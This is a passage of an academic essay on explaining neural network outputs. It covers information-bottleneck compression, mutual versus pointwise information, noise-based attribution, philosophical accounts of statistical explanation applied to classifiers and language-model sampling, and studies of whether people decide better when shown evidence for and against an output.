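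Later studies found compression in more kinds of network. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) report in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that compression does not require a function like tanh if the estimator adapts to the network's activity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also lists compression in ReLU networks whose task includes irrelevant information and in VGG16, a large image classifier. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) states that ReLU networks can generalise without compression in the standard sense, but proposes a different measure that does show a compression phase in them.

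Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided binning by training 375 networks in which the hidden neurons they measured always output either 0 or 1, so the mutual information was finite. Even then, an estimate is reliable only for layers of up to about seven neurons with 800 samples, or ten with 10,000. In a larger layer, almost every sample produces a different pattern of activity, and the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of samples whatever the network has learned. They calculate that one earlier study, which allowed 256 levels of activity per neuron, would have needed about 10³⁵ samples for a layer of eight neurons.

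Most of their experiments showed clear compression. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended up with little more than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits, which suggests that it had reduced the images to about ten patterns. But compression did not reliably improve accuracy. Of the 19 comparisons they report, compression was associated with significantly higher accuracy in four and significantly lower accuracy in 12, though two of those 12 involved layers too wide for reliable estimates. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information about the input by dropping irrelevant details or by failing to learn relevant ones.

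The evidence from language models is more favourable to the original theory. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the OLMo2 models through training. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the words to be predicted, then lost information about the input. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but compressed little afterwards. Among 47 models from several developers, those with more information about the output per bit of information about the input tended to score higher on six benchmarks (correlation 0.52).

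The objection about bins also applies to these results. Conklin and colleagues estimate information by comparing each internal state with a set of randomly chosen directions, a smoother form of binning that is not part of the network's own computation either. They say that their estimates are suitable for comparing models on the same data but may not match the true entropy. A correlation across models also does not show whether compression causes better performance.

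*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the debate as ongoing, though it seems settled that compression is common by some measures and neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Räz's link between Salmon and deep learning relies partly on the theory that networks implicitly solve the bottleneck problem, so the dispute weakens that part of his argument. But one can still group a trained network's inputs by its outputs, however the network learned to produce them.

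### Information has a size but no direction

Mutual information cannot distinguish a factor that favours an output from one that opposes it. Suppose an output has an overall probability of 0.5, and factors A and B are each present in half of all inputs. A raises the probability to 0.9, while B lowers it to 0.1. Since the average is 0.5, the probability must be 0.1 without A and 0.9 without B, so both factors have the same mutual information with the output.

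| Factor | Probability when present | Probability when absent | Mutual information | Pointwise information when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits | +0.85 bits |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | −2.32 bits |

Learning whether A is present reduces the uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and so does learning whether B is present. Both factors therefore have the same mutual information with the output. Mutual information depends on how much a factor changes the probability of the output, not on whether it raises or lowers that probability.

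Greeno's measure of explanatory power has the same property because it is the mutual information between the explanatory factors and the outcome. In the strep example, the two cells are equally common and have the same probabilities as the table, 0.9 and 0.1, so the strain and the treatment together have an explanatory power of 0.53 bits. Shalizi points out that Salmon's cells carry all of this information.

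Greeno also proved a simple form of Fano's inequality, which relates the remaining uncertainty to the frequency of wrong guesses. With 0.47 bits remaining, anyone who uses the strain and the treatment to predict recovery will be wrong at least 10% of the time. This makes the measure useful for judging how well a set of factors predicts recovery in a population. But its value is 0.53 bits whether a patient's quick recovery was likely or unlikely, so it cannot show whether the factors favoured that recovery.

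Pointwise mutual information restores the sign by considering one input and one outcome:

i(x; y) = log₂ [ P(y|x) / P(y) ]

Pointwise mutual information is positive if x makes y more probable, negative if x makes y less probable, and zero if x makes no difference. *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) calls the negative values "misinformation", although the evidence need not be false. For example, a resistant strain makes a quick recovery less likely, even when the patient recovers quickly.

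Averaging over the possible outcomes removes the sign of a factor's relevance. When factor A is present, it carries +0.85 bits about the output and −2.32 bits about the output's absence. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. This average cannot be negative, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Positive and negative pointwise values are hard to compare in size. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, so the value for evidence in favor of the output cannot exceed 1 bit, while the value for evidence against it has no lower limit. On the log-odds scale, A and B have equal and opposite effects of 3.17 bits.

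Applied to the chest network, with all eight inputs equally common, the two measures give:

| Feature | Mutual information with pneumonia | Pointwise information about pneumonia when present |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.117 bits | +0.52 bits |
| Fever | 0.025 bits | +0.26 bits |
| Normal oxygen | 0.058 bits | −0.53 bits |

Mutual information ranks the oxygen reading second but does not show that a normal value counts against pneumonia. The pointwise values do show this, but they compare patients who have a feature with all patients. The comparison can instead start from patients with an opacity and a fever, half of whom have normal oxygen. For these patients, learning that the oxygen is normal lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.75 to 0.62, which gives a pointwise information of −0.27 bits.

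### Attribution by adding noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, turned the bottleneck into an attribution method for image classifiers. They take a trained network and replace part of the activity in one of its middle layers with noise. If R is the original activity, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. Each position in the layer has its own λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 lets all the information through, and a value of 0 leaves only noise.

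For each image, the method starts with λ close to 1 everywhere, then adjusts it to minimise

classification loss + β × information passed on

The classification loss is smaller when the network gives the target class a higher probability. Here β multiplies the penalty on information, so a larger β means less detail, the opposite of its effect in Tishby and colleagues' formula. Each position's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the next layer receives and pure noise. Adding the scores over all channels gives a heatmap in bits. In one picture of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored almost zero.

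None of these scores can be negative, and evidence against the class tends to score zero. Suppose the method is applied directly to the chest patient's three features, with a randomly chosen patient's oxygen reading as the noise. Replacing the normal reading raises the average probability of pneumonia from 0.62 to 0.75, which reduces the classification loss, and it also reduces the information passed on. Because both terms fall, the method removes the reading whatever the value of β, and gives it the same score as a feature that the network ignores.

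Schulz and colleagues observed this in real networks. After the adjustment, the network usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which they took as a sign that the noise had removed only negative evidence. They guarantee that a region with a score of zero is not necessary for the prediction, and the normal oxygen reading is indeed not necessary. But they note that the network may still use information from such a region when there is no noise. The network does use the oxygen reading, even though its score is zero.

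The method is good at finding objects. On 11,849 photographs, Schulz and colleagues counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a box around the object. For the network ResNet-50, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best other method. As with Grad-CAM, this test does not measure whether the method shows which regions opposed the class. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) extends the method from a middle layer to the input. The mask still lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to let through only features with predictive information.

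*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) uses pointwise information instead, so its scores are also in bits but can be negative. Its maps show which parts of an image support a class and which oppose it. As a check, the researchers gradually removed the negative evidence from ImageNet photographs, and the average probability of the networks' top prediction rose. The method produces a second map of "information gain", which has no sign.

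In the chest example, the occlusion score of the log-probability is a score of this kind. Normal oxygen scores −0.27 bits when the baseline is an average over normal and low readings, and −0.50 bits when the baseline is a low reading.

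## Where learned models differ from the cases statistical explanation was built for

Räz's proof connects Salmon's homogeneous partitions with minimal sufficient statistics. It does not show that Salmon's reasons for including probability-lowering factors carry over to neural networks. Räz himself makes a narrower claim, giving up statistical relevance as an account of why a single outcome occurred but keeping it as one of general relations between variables.

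This is a large concession, because a minimal sufficient statistic is a property of the whole distribution of inputs and outcomes and so is the same for every patient. It can support a general statement, such as that patients with normal oxygen tend to get lower predicted probabilities of pneumonia. Explaining one patient's label also requires the premise that placing a case in a cell explains its outcome, which is the part of Salmon's model that Woodward rejects. Räz's result therefore does not by itself support explanations of single outputs, with or without negatively relevant factors.

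Whether Salmon's arguments apply to single outputs depends on how closely a trained classifier resembles an infection or a decaying atom. A classifier differs from both in at least five ways. Some of these weaken the case for negative factors, and others strengthen it.

### A complete input leaves nothing to chance

A trained classifier normally gives the same scores every time it receives the same input. Suppose again that the eight inputs of the chest network are equally common, and that the outcome is the label "pneumonia". Half of the inputs get this label, but only one of the four with normal oxygen does, so normal oxygen lowers the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.25. Among inputs with an opacity and a fever, however, the probability is 1 whatever the oxygen level. Given the full input, the label's probability is 0 or 1, so a factor can lower it only when part of the input is unknown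 or allowed to vary.

The case for including negative factors is weaker when explaining a classifier's label. Salmon's best argument for including them was about chance processes, and the label is not a chance result. One can deduce it from the weights and the input, as Hempel wanted, and for the chest patient the deduction works without the oxygen reading. The reading is also excluded under Salmon's model, because oxygen is statistically irrelevant to the label among patients with an opacity and a fever.

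Determinism strengthens the case for scores. The patient's 0.62 is an exact number that depends on the oxygen reading, and anyone can check what it would have been with a different reading. Woodward doubted that a theory can explain a single chance event, but the score is not a chance event.

Only some of Salmon's examples involve real chance, so the contrast with them is also weaker than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that results in quantum mechanics rule out hidden factors that would settle whether a particle gets through a barrier. Nobody has such a result for strep infections, where the patient's immune system and general health and the exact strain of bacteria probably all matter. Researchers who study juvenile delinquency, another of Salmon's examples, often use equations that are deterministic when read literally, with an error term for unmeasured influences.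 The strep patient's 0.1 may therefore reflect missing information, just as the 0.25 for normal oxygen does. A classifier is more like these cases than like radioactive decay, except that anyone with access to the full input can supply the missing information.

### The computed probability and the frequency in the world

A network's softmax output for a label need not match how often the label is correct. Suppose that, for patients with an opacity and a fever, the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.88 when oxygen is low and 0.62 when it is normal. Suppose also that pneumonia is actually present in 40% of those with normal oxygen but only 35% of those with low oxygen, because many of the low-oxygen patients have heart failure instead. Normal oxygen is then negatively relevant to the network's output but positively relevant to the disease.

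If 0.62 is inaccurate, that does not affect the case for including the reading in an explanation of the output, since the network still computed 0.62 from that reading. The inaccuracy does weaken any attempt to use the network's numbers to explain the disease, because Salmon's model requires correct probabilities.

The computed probability also depends on the temperature, a setting that has no counterpart in the world. Users of language models can divide all the logits by this number before applying softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near zero concentrates them on the most probable option (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*).

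A network's output probabilities depend on the temperature setting, whereas the probability that a uranium nucleus will decay within a year depends on no such setting. Changing the temperature can even reverse the sign of a feature's effect. In the earlier example with three classes, a feature raised A's logit from 1 to 2 and B's from −3 to 0, and left C's at 0. At a temperature of 1, the feature raises the probability of A from 0.72 to 0.79. At a temperature of 3, it lowers that probability from 0.51 to 0.49, so it is now negatively relevant to A, although neither the network's weights nor the input has changed.

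### The choice of population

Salmon requires that no further factor, known or unknown, would divide a cell. The strep example probably fails this requirement, for the reasons above. A network can meet it more easily, because only the input and the weights affect its output. For a network as small as the one in the chest example, one can check every cell by running the network.

A question about a network's output does not come with a reference population, so the analyst has to choose a baseline. As with the moderate dose of the drug, that choice can determine whether a factor's relevance is positive or negative. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) compute Shapley values for parts of a prompt, using an empty prompt as the baseline. Shapley's original theory assigns a value of zero when there are no players, but a language model can still respond to an empty prompt, so they measure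 that response and compare responses to other prompts with it. This is a reasonable convention, but few people send empty prompts, and a phrase that lowers an answer's probability relative to an empty prompt may raise it relative to the prompts people do send.

This weakens the case only for claims that leave the baseline unstated. Salmon's model also involves a choice. It explains why a member of some class A has a property B, and the person asking the question picks A. For example, the prior probability for strep patients in general differs from that for untreated ones.

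*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explaining networks, similarly argues that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers have chosen, as they are free to do, which questions it should answer, on which inputs, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. A network already in use also has an obvious default population, the cases it receives, and an analyst who prefers another baseline should be able to give a reason.

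### Cells and features

Salmon's model gives each cell a probability, but an attribution method has to score individual features. The strep patient's probability of quick recovery is 0.8 lower than that of a treated patient with an ordinary strain. Shapley values assign −0.4 each to the resistant strain and the missing treatment. Occlusion assigns zero to each, because correcting only one of them would not have helped.

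Salmon's model doesn't assign scores to individual factors, so it is compatible with both sets of scores. It gives a reason to mention the strain and the treatment, but not to say that either one contributed −0.4, so it supports signed attribution scores less than it supports negative factors in general. The choice between −0.4 and zero has to rest on something else, such as the question being asked. If a doctor wants to know how much penicillin alone would have helped this patient, the answer is zero. But two zeros don't explain why the patient's chances were so much worse than those of a treated patient with an ordinary strain.

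### Setting a network's inputs

Salmon abandoned his original model partly because statistics alone often cannot identify causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in the barometer example, the statistics would be the same if the reading changed the air pressure, which then caused the storm. Moving the needle by hand would rule this out, but Salmon's model uses only the statistics.

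Such experiments are easy to run on a network. A researcher can change the oxygen reading, keep everything else fixed and run the network again. For the chest network, eight runs show the effect of every feature in every combination. The objection is therefore much weaker for the model's behaviour, though it is as strong as ever for the disease. Of the differences between networks and the earlier cases, this one most helps the case for negative factors. Normal oxygen is a counteracting cause of the output in Humphreys's sense, and the evidence for that is better than for almost any factor in medicine.

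Experiments are less conclusive about which internal part of a network is responsible for its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one node is 1. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is switched off. In this example, A alone, B alone and the pair all qualify as circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

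Further experiments can distinguish between the candidate explanations. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, but an explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way. But according to the paper, in a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, researchers do not know in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidates.

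In a slightly changed version of this example, removing internal parts one at a time misses a negative factor that changing the input reveals. The output is now 0 if at least one node is 1, and 1 otherwise, so changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But when X is 1, switching off A alone or B alone leaves the output at 0, so occlusion gives both nodes a score of zero.

### Words drawn at random

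Language models usually add a random step. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampler then uses these probabilities to draw one token at random and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose a user asks a question and adds a phrase that asks the model to be encouraging. The first word of the answer has these probabilities:

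| First word | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| No | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Maybe | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the sampler draws "no", it has produced an improbable output that the phrase made less probable. This resembles the strep patient's quick recovery, so the same argument and disagreement about chance results apply. Salmon would include the phrase in an explanation of "no". Humphreys would say that the model wrote "no" despite the phrase, and would look for something in the prompt that favoured it. Woodward would explain only why "no" had a probability of 0.02.

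Hempel's requirement of high probability is hard to defend here. If a response has 100 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8, the whole response had a probability of about 1 in 5 billion, so the requirement would rule out explanations of almost all long responses. But as with Jeffrey's coin tosses, a response can be this improbable even if nothing in the prompt lowered its probability.

The comparison with Salmon's cases breaks down at the random seed. Computers usually produce random numbers from a generator whose internal state determines them. One way to draw a token, called the Gumbel-max trick, is

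token = the t with the highest value of log p(t) + u_t

where p(t) is the token's probability and each u_t is an independent random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This draws every token with exactly the right probability. As Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out, the text is fully determined once the random numbers are fixed. If one counts the generator's state as part of the input, "no" was certain, and the language model is as deterministic as the chest network. But the state has nothing to do with the question or the phrase, and readers of the answer almost never know it. For them, it seems reasonable to treat the draw as chance.

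Access to the random numbers also makes it possible to check whether the model would have produced "no" without the phrase. Nobody can answer the corresponding question about a uranium nucleus. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state for each token, change the text and reuse the same random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the same noise, so that the new text stays similar to the original.

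In the example, the Gumbel-max sampler would still have drawn "no" without the phrase. Removing the phrase multiplies the probability of "no" by 5 and that of "maybe" by only 1.5, and it lowers the probability of "yes". "No" already had the highest total of log-probability and Gumbel noise, and its total rises the most, so it stays highest. The choice of "no" did not depend on the phrase, so "despite" describes the case well.

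A different sampler can give the opposite answer. Suppose it assigns each word an interval between 0 and 1, in the order of the table, and then draws a number. With the phrase, "no" gets the interval from 0.58 to 0.60. Without the phrase, "no" gets the interval from 0.30 to 0.40, and every number above 0.40 gives "maybe". So every draw that produced "no" with the phrase would have produced "maybe" without it. The word "no" depends on the phrase even though the phrase made it less probable, which looks like the kind of dependence Woodward requires of an explanation.

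That would be surprising but unconvincing support for negative factors, because the order of the list should not affect whether the phrase explains the answer. If "no" came first, it would get the numbers below 0.02 with the phrase and those below 0.10 without it, and the dependence would disappear.

Ravfogel and colleagues state the general problem that two descriptions of the sampling can give the same probabilities, even after any intervention, but differ on what a particular draw would have been. They choose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and has a long history in research on decisions. Chatzi and colleagues choose it because it tends to keep the original token unless the change makes some other token relatively more likely. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such methods always increase the probability of the observed token in the imagined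 alternative. A finding that a word would have appeared anyway is therefore partly a product of the method.

Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling. If the sampler kept only the most probable words needed to reach a total probability of 0.95, the phrase would reduce the probability of "no" from 0.10 to zero. The phrase would then help explain why the system never answered "no", but there would be no improbable "no" to explain.

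### Estimates and tests

Random responses also make attribution scores uncertain. Naudot and colleagues score the parts of a prompt by how similar the response to each shortened prompt is to the response to the full one. Shapley's formula uses the result for each shortened prompt several times, adding it in some places and subtracting it in others. If the model produces a new response each time, these terms need not cancel, and the scores may no longer add up to the total. Storing the first response to each shortened prompt and reusing it makes the scores add up again.

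Suppose a phrase lowers the probability that a network answers "yes" from 0.6 to 0.5, and an analyst draws one response with the phrase and one without it. There is a 20% chance that only the response with the phrase is "yes", which would give a negatively relevant phrase a positive score. Storing the two responses would preserve the mistake. Averaging 1,000 responses with the phrase and 1,000 without it would almost always give the right sign, and reading the probabilities directly from the network, where possible, avoids the problem.

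Explanations can need statistical care even when the network is deterministic. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard explanations as summary statistics of complicated functions and complain that researchers rarely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people ask. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats each explanation as an estimate that needs a measure of uncertainty and a test against alternatives. Its title refers to an experiment by Bennett and colleagues (2009), who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

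The paper's basic test is to repeat an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Probes are simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's internal activity. In one study, probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT, so their success is not evidence that training taught the network about sentiment.

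Comparing the chest network with random copies cannot show whether normal oxygen lowered this patient's score, because a network with random weights also has negative weights, and its inputs really do lower its outputs. The comparison is relevant to the more general claim that the network learned to treat normal oxygen as evidence against pneumonia. A minus sign alone is weak evidence for that claim, since a random weight is typically negative half the time.

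Boge and Mosig propose a different standard, which they apply mainly to explanations of the world. An explanation derived from attribution scores should be precise enough to be proved wrong and should predict something that its rivals do not. A claim about the chest network meets this standard easily. If the network uses the oxygen reading as evidence against pneumonia, changing the reading to low will raise the output. If it ignores the reading, the output will stay the same.

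Their account of testing relies on a measure of explanatory power from Schupbach and Sprenger (2011). For a hypothesis h and evidence e, and leaving background knowledge implicit, it is

[ P(h | e) − P(h | not e) ] / [ P(h | e) + P(h | not e) ]

This measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that h would better explain the absence of e. Boge and Mosig use it for hypotheses, but one can also apply it to a single feature. If all the patients in a group have an opacity and a fever, half of them have normal oxygen, and the chest network's probabilities are correct, then normal oxygen has an explanatory power of −0.29 for pneumonia and +0.29 for its absence. On this measure, a fact cannot explain both an outcome and its absence, which agrees with Humphreys and not with Salmon.

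Boge and Mosig's best example for claims about the world is a study by Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021), who trained models to recognise chemical compounds that act on two drug targets instead of one. Shapley values showed that the models often relied on a caffeine structure within the compound. This suggested that the structure itself causes the double action, and a search of the literature found a separate class of caffeine compounds that acted on both targets.

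Boge and Mosig conclude that no other reasonable explanation remained. That seems too strong, because searching for more compounds that fit doesn't show how compounds with the caffeine structure differ from those without it. Some compounds in the study had the structure but acted on only one target, and the models misclassified almost all of them. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest a better test, comparing many varied compounds that have the structure with many that lack it. Consistently negative scores for a structure would suggest that it prevents double action, and testing that hypothesis would require the same comparison.

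## When an explanation should report factors against the output

What an explanation of an output should include depends on its readers, who may want to trust the output, check it, challenge it or predict the next one. The explanation should include a factor that counted against the output if omitting it would mislead readers about how strong the case for the output was or what would change the output.

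### Near-ties

Suppose two networks each give a label a logit of 0.5. In the first, one factor contributes +5 and another contributes −4.5. In the second, a single factor contributes +0.5.

| | Two-factor network | One-factor network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| List of positive contributions | +5 | +0.5 |
| Probability that the list suggests | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Probability if the supporting factor were 15% weaker | 0.44 | 0.60 |
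| Probability without the supporting factor | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A reader who sees only "+5" will think the two-factor network was almost certain. Printing the probability of 0.62 next to the list corrects that impression, but then the numbers do not add up, just as the chest patient's Shapley values did not add up without the negative one.

Knowing about the opposing factor also helps a reader decide what to check. The probability should have been 0.99 if the −4.5 came from a faulty reading, or 0.01 if the +5 did. Checking either reading could therefore move the probability from 0.62 to nearly 1 or nearly 0, whereas in the one-factor network a check can move it no further than 0.50.

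Contributions on the log-odds scale have a close relative in statistics called the weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes as a basis for explaining models. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a hypothesis h and a feature x_i as

log [ P(x_i | h) / P(x_i | not h) ]

The weight of evidence that a factor x_i provides for a hypothesis h is the change in the log-odds of h when one learns x_i. If the two-factor network's contributions were accurate weights of evidence, the +5 would come from a finding that is 148 times as probable when h is true as when it is false, and the −4.5 from one that is 90 times as probable when h is false as when it is true. Having both findings would be reason to suspect an error in one of them or a very unusual case.

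Many opposing factors matter much less. If the contributions are +5 and −0.1, omitting the −0.1 changes the probability that a reader would infer by less than 0.001. Readers who only want to predict labels may also do better with a short rule, as participants did in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of anchors.

Readers who plan to rely on a supporting factor in new cases need to know what can work against it. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons for all sailors in 1797, yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice to preserve it, or storing it in copper tubes, had made it much less effective. Researchers could explain the failures only once they had identified vitamin C. An explanation that credited the lemons but left out the copper would have been true, but it would have done little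 to help later crews prevent scurvy.

### Long lists

Listing opposing factors takes up space. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, and its display of the six most positive ones left out terms that totaled −0.22 for one patient. A simple remedy is to add two lines to such a display, giving separate totals for the unlisted positive and negative terms. A single line with the net total would make the displayed numbers add up, but −0.22 could also be the result of +3 and −3.22, in which case the evidence for and against would be nearly balanced for that patient.

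Humphreys accepts incomplete explanations in other cases besides the smoker's cancer. The earth's angular momentum, for example, exceeds the constant value that a simple model predicts. He attributes the excess to three influences, including tides that the sun's heat raises in the atmosphere, "despite" the slowing effect of ordinary tidal friction. Geophysicists know that other influences exist but have not identified them. A list of causes can be incomplete in this way without misleading anyone, but a list of amounts should meet a higher standard because readers will add the amounts up.

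### Factors that readers take for reasons

Suppose a report on the chest patient lists "opacity, oxygen, fever" in order of importance. Readers who know that pneumonia tends to reduce oxygen levels will probably assume that this patient's oxygen was low and contributed to the diagnosis. They would have been better off if the report had left oxygen out.

Humphreys's format, "because of the opacity and the fever, despite the normal oxygen level", prevents this misreading. Plus and minus signs can do the same, but the reader has to know which output they refer to. Humphreys's wording also works when there are no numbers.

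Another remedy is to explain the network's confidence instead of its label. *Show me the evidence* (2026) does this in a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Participants saw a claim, the system's verdict and certainty, and an explanation that highlighted which parts of the evidence raised that certainty and which lowered it. The parts that lowered the certainty help explain why it was not higher, so readers have less reason to mistake them for support.

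An explanation should combine a suppressor variable with the input it helps interpret. For example, if a network uses a patient's age only to interpret a blood pressure reading, the explanation should report one factor, such as "blood pressure for the patient's age", rather than say that the network gave its output "despite" the patient's age.

### Checking a sign before reporting it

A factor's sign can depend on the baseline, the other features and the choice of output, so a report could easily describe a factor as opposing an output when it did not. The writer should state the comparison and test the claim by removing the factor and running the network again. The output should rise if the factor counted against it.

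This test adds nothing to an occlusion score, which is already the result of such a test. It is more informative for Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which are calculated differently and can therefore fail it. In *Seeing Why*, deleting the pixels with the most negative scores raised the accuracy of both image classifiers. This earlier evidence is encouraging, but it is an average over many images, and a report on a single case needs the sign to be right in that case.

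The test can also miss factors when one still has the same effect after another is removed, as occlusion did with the strep patient's resistant strain and lack of treatment. A writer should therefore also remove the suspected opposing factors together and, if only the joint removal has an effect, report them as a group.

Sometimes a factor's sign changes between two comparisons that are equally reasonable for the reader's question. The report can then call the factor "mixed", as Eells would, and give both results. If there is no room for both, it seems better to leave the factor out than to print a minus sign that many readers would misread.

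### An output with nothing in its favour

The "because, despite" format works poorly when no feature supports the output. Suppose a network adds a constant of 3, its intercept, to the logit for every input, and has two features that contribute −1 each. An input with both features has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. A list of positive factors would be empty, and a list of all factors would contain only reasons to expect a different label.

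If the network always outputs the more probable label, neither feature affects the label, because the logit is at least 1 for every input. In Darwiche and Hirth's terms, the empty set is a sufficient reason. The most useful fact to report is that the network gives every input this label, which neither kind of list would show.

The philosophical positions differ more clearly if a sampler draws the label with a probability of 0.73, since the result is then a chance event. Suppose the four combinations of the two features are equally common:

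| Position | What a report would contain |
|---|---|
| Hempel | The label was to be expected, because inputs with both features have a probability of 0.73 |
| Salmon | The prior of 0.86, the cells with probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, and the fact that this input is in the 0.73 cell |
| Van Fraassen | Some fact that favours this label over the other, which neither feature does |
| Humphreys | Both features after "despite", and nothing after "because" unless the intercept is a cause |
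| Woodward | Why the probability was 0.73, but not why the sampler drew this label |

Under Humphreys's account, the intercept may well be a cause, because he counts a system having a property as an event, and an intercept of 3 is a property of the network. If the intercept had been 0, the probability would have been 0.12. One could therefore say that the network output the label because of its intercept, despite both features.

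That is accurate, but few readers know what an intercept is. A plainer report would read, "For an input with neither feature, the probability is 0.95. The two features lowered it to 0.73." This wording also works for the other examples, and it shows the reader which comparison the signs depend on. If the engineers had recorded the absence of each feature instead of its presence, the same network would have an intercept of 1, and both contributions would be zero for this input. A report that began with the intercept would then start at 0.73 and have no factors to list. The writer therefore has to choose a starting input that is meaningful to the reader, however the data are coded.

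### Do people decide better when they see both sides?

In 2023 Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the decision to a person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend", where the system gives one answer and explains why it is correct. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that computational argumentation, which represents arguments in a form that a computer can evaluate, would give evaluative AI a formal basis and let people contest the system's reasoning.

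Evidence against a hypothesis can differ from a factor that lowered a network's output, because a system can list good arguments against its answer even if they had no influence on that answer. The two coincide if the evidence comes from the model's own calculation, as in the experiments of Le and colleagues.

They asked people recruited online to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Their model was a naive Bayes classifier, so the weights of evidence for the six features simply add up. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

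- the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it;
- the same weights, but without the prediction;
- the weights of evidence for all three prices, without a prediction.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they followed the model less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it slightly more often when it was right. They also relied more on the evidence and less on what they already knew about houses. But every group saw both positive and negative weights, so the experiments tested the effect of covering several hypotheses, not the effect of including evidence against them.

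Le and colleagues also suggest multiplying each weight by a number for how important an expert thinks the feature is. A skin specialist, for example, would give thick hair in a photograph of a mole an importance of zero. That makes sense for diagnosing the patient, but in a report on the model's output it would hide that the model had used the hair, which the specialist should know before trusting the output.

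In the largest recent study, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social media site and choose the law each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single law suggested by an AI, with a short justification. Another 150 saw AI arguments for and against several laws, with no suggestion, and the remaining 150 had no AI help. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

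| | One suggestion with a justification | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large and statistically robust. It was greatest when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as confusing incitement with hate speech, and smaller when the AI pointed to an irrelevant law, a mistake people more often noticed anyway. The 4.7-point disadvantage when the AI was right could be real or due to chance.

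Taken at face value, these figures imply that arguments for and against lead to more correct reports than a single suggestion only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. The experiment made the AI wrong half the time, which is much worse than most people would accept from a tool they use every day. The break-even point would depend on the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

People who saw both sides wrote no better reasons for their reports than people in the other groups. When the AI had suggested too broad a law, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, but this difference was not statistically significant.

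The study supports Miller's proposal better than it supports adding a "despite" line to an explanation. The group that did better saw opposing arguments, but it also saw several options and no recommendation, and any of these could have caused the better results. To isolate the effect of opposing factors, researchers would have to show two groups the same prediction and the same supporting factors, and show the opposing factors to only one group. They should also include near-ties, where leaving out the opposing factors matters most.

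### Reasons for refusing credit

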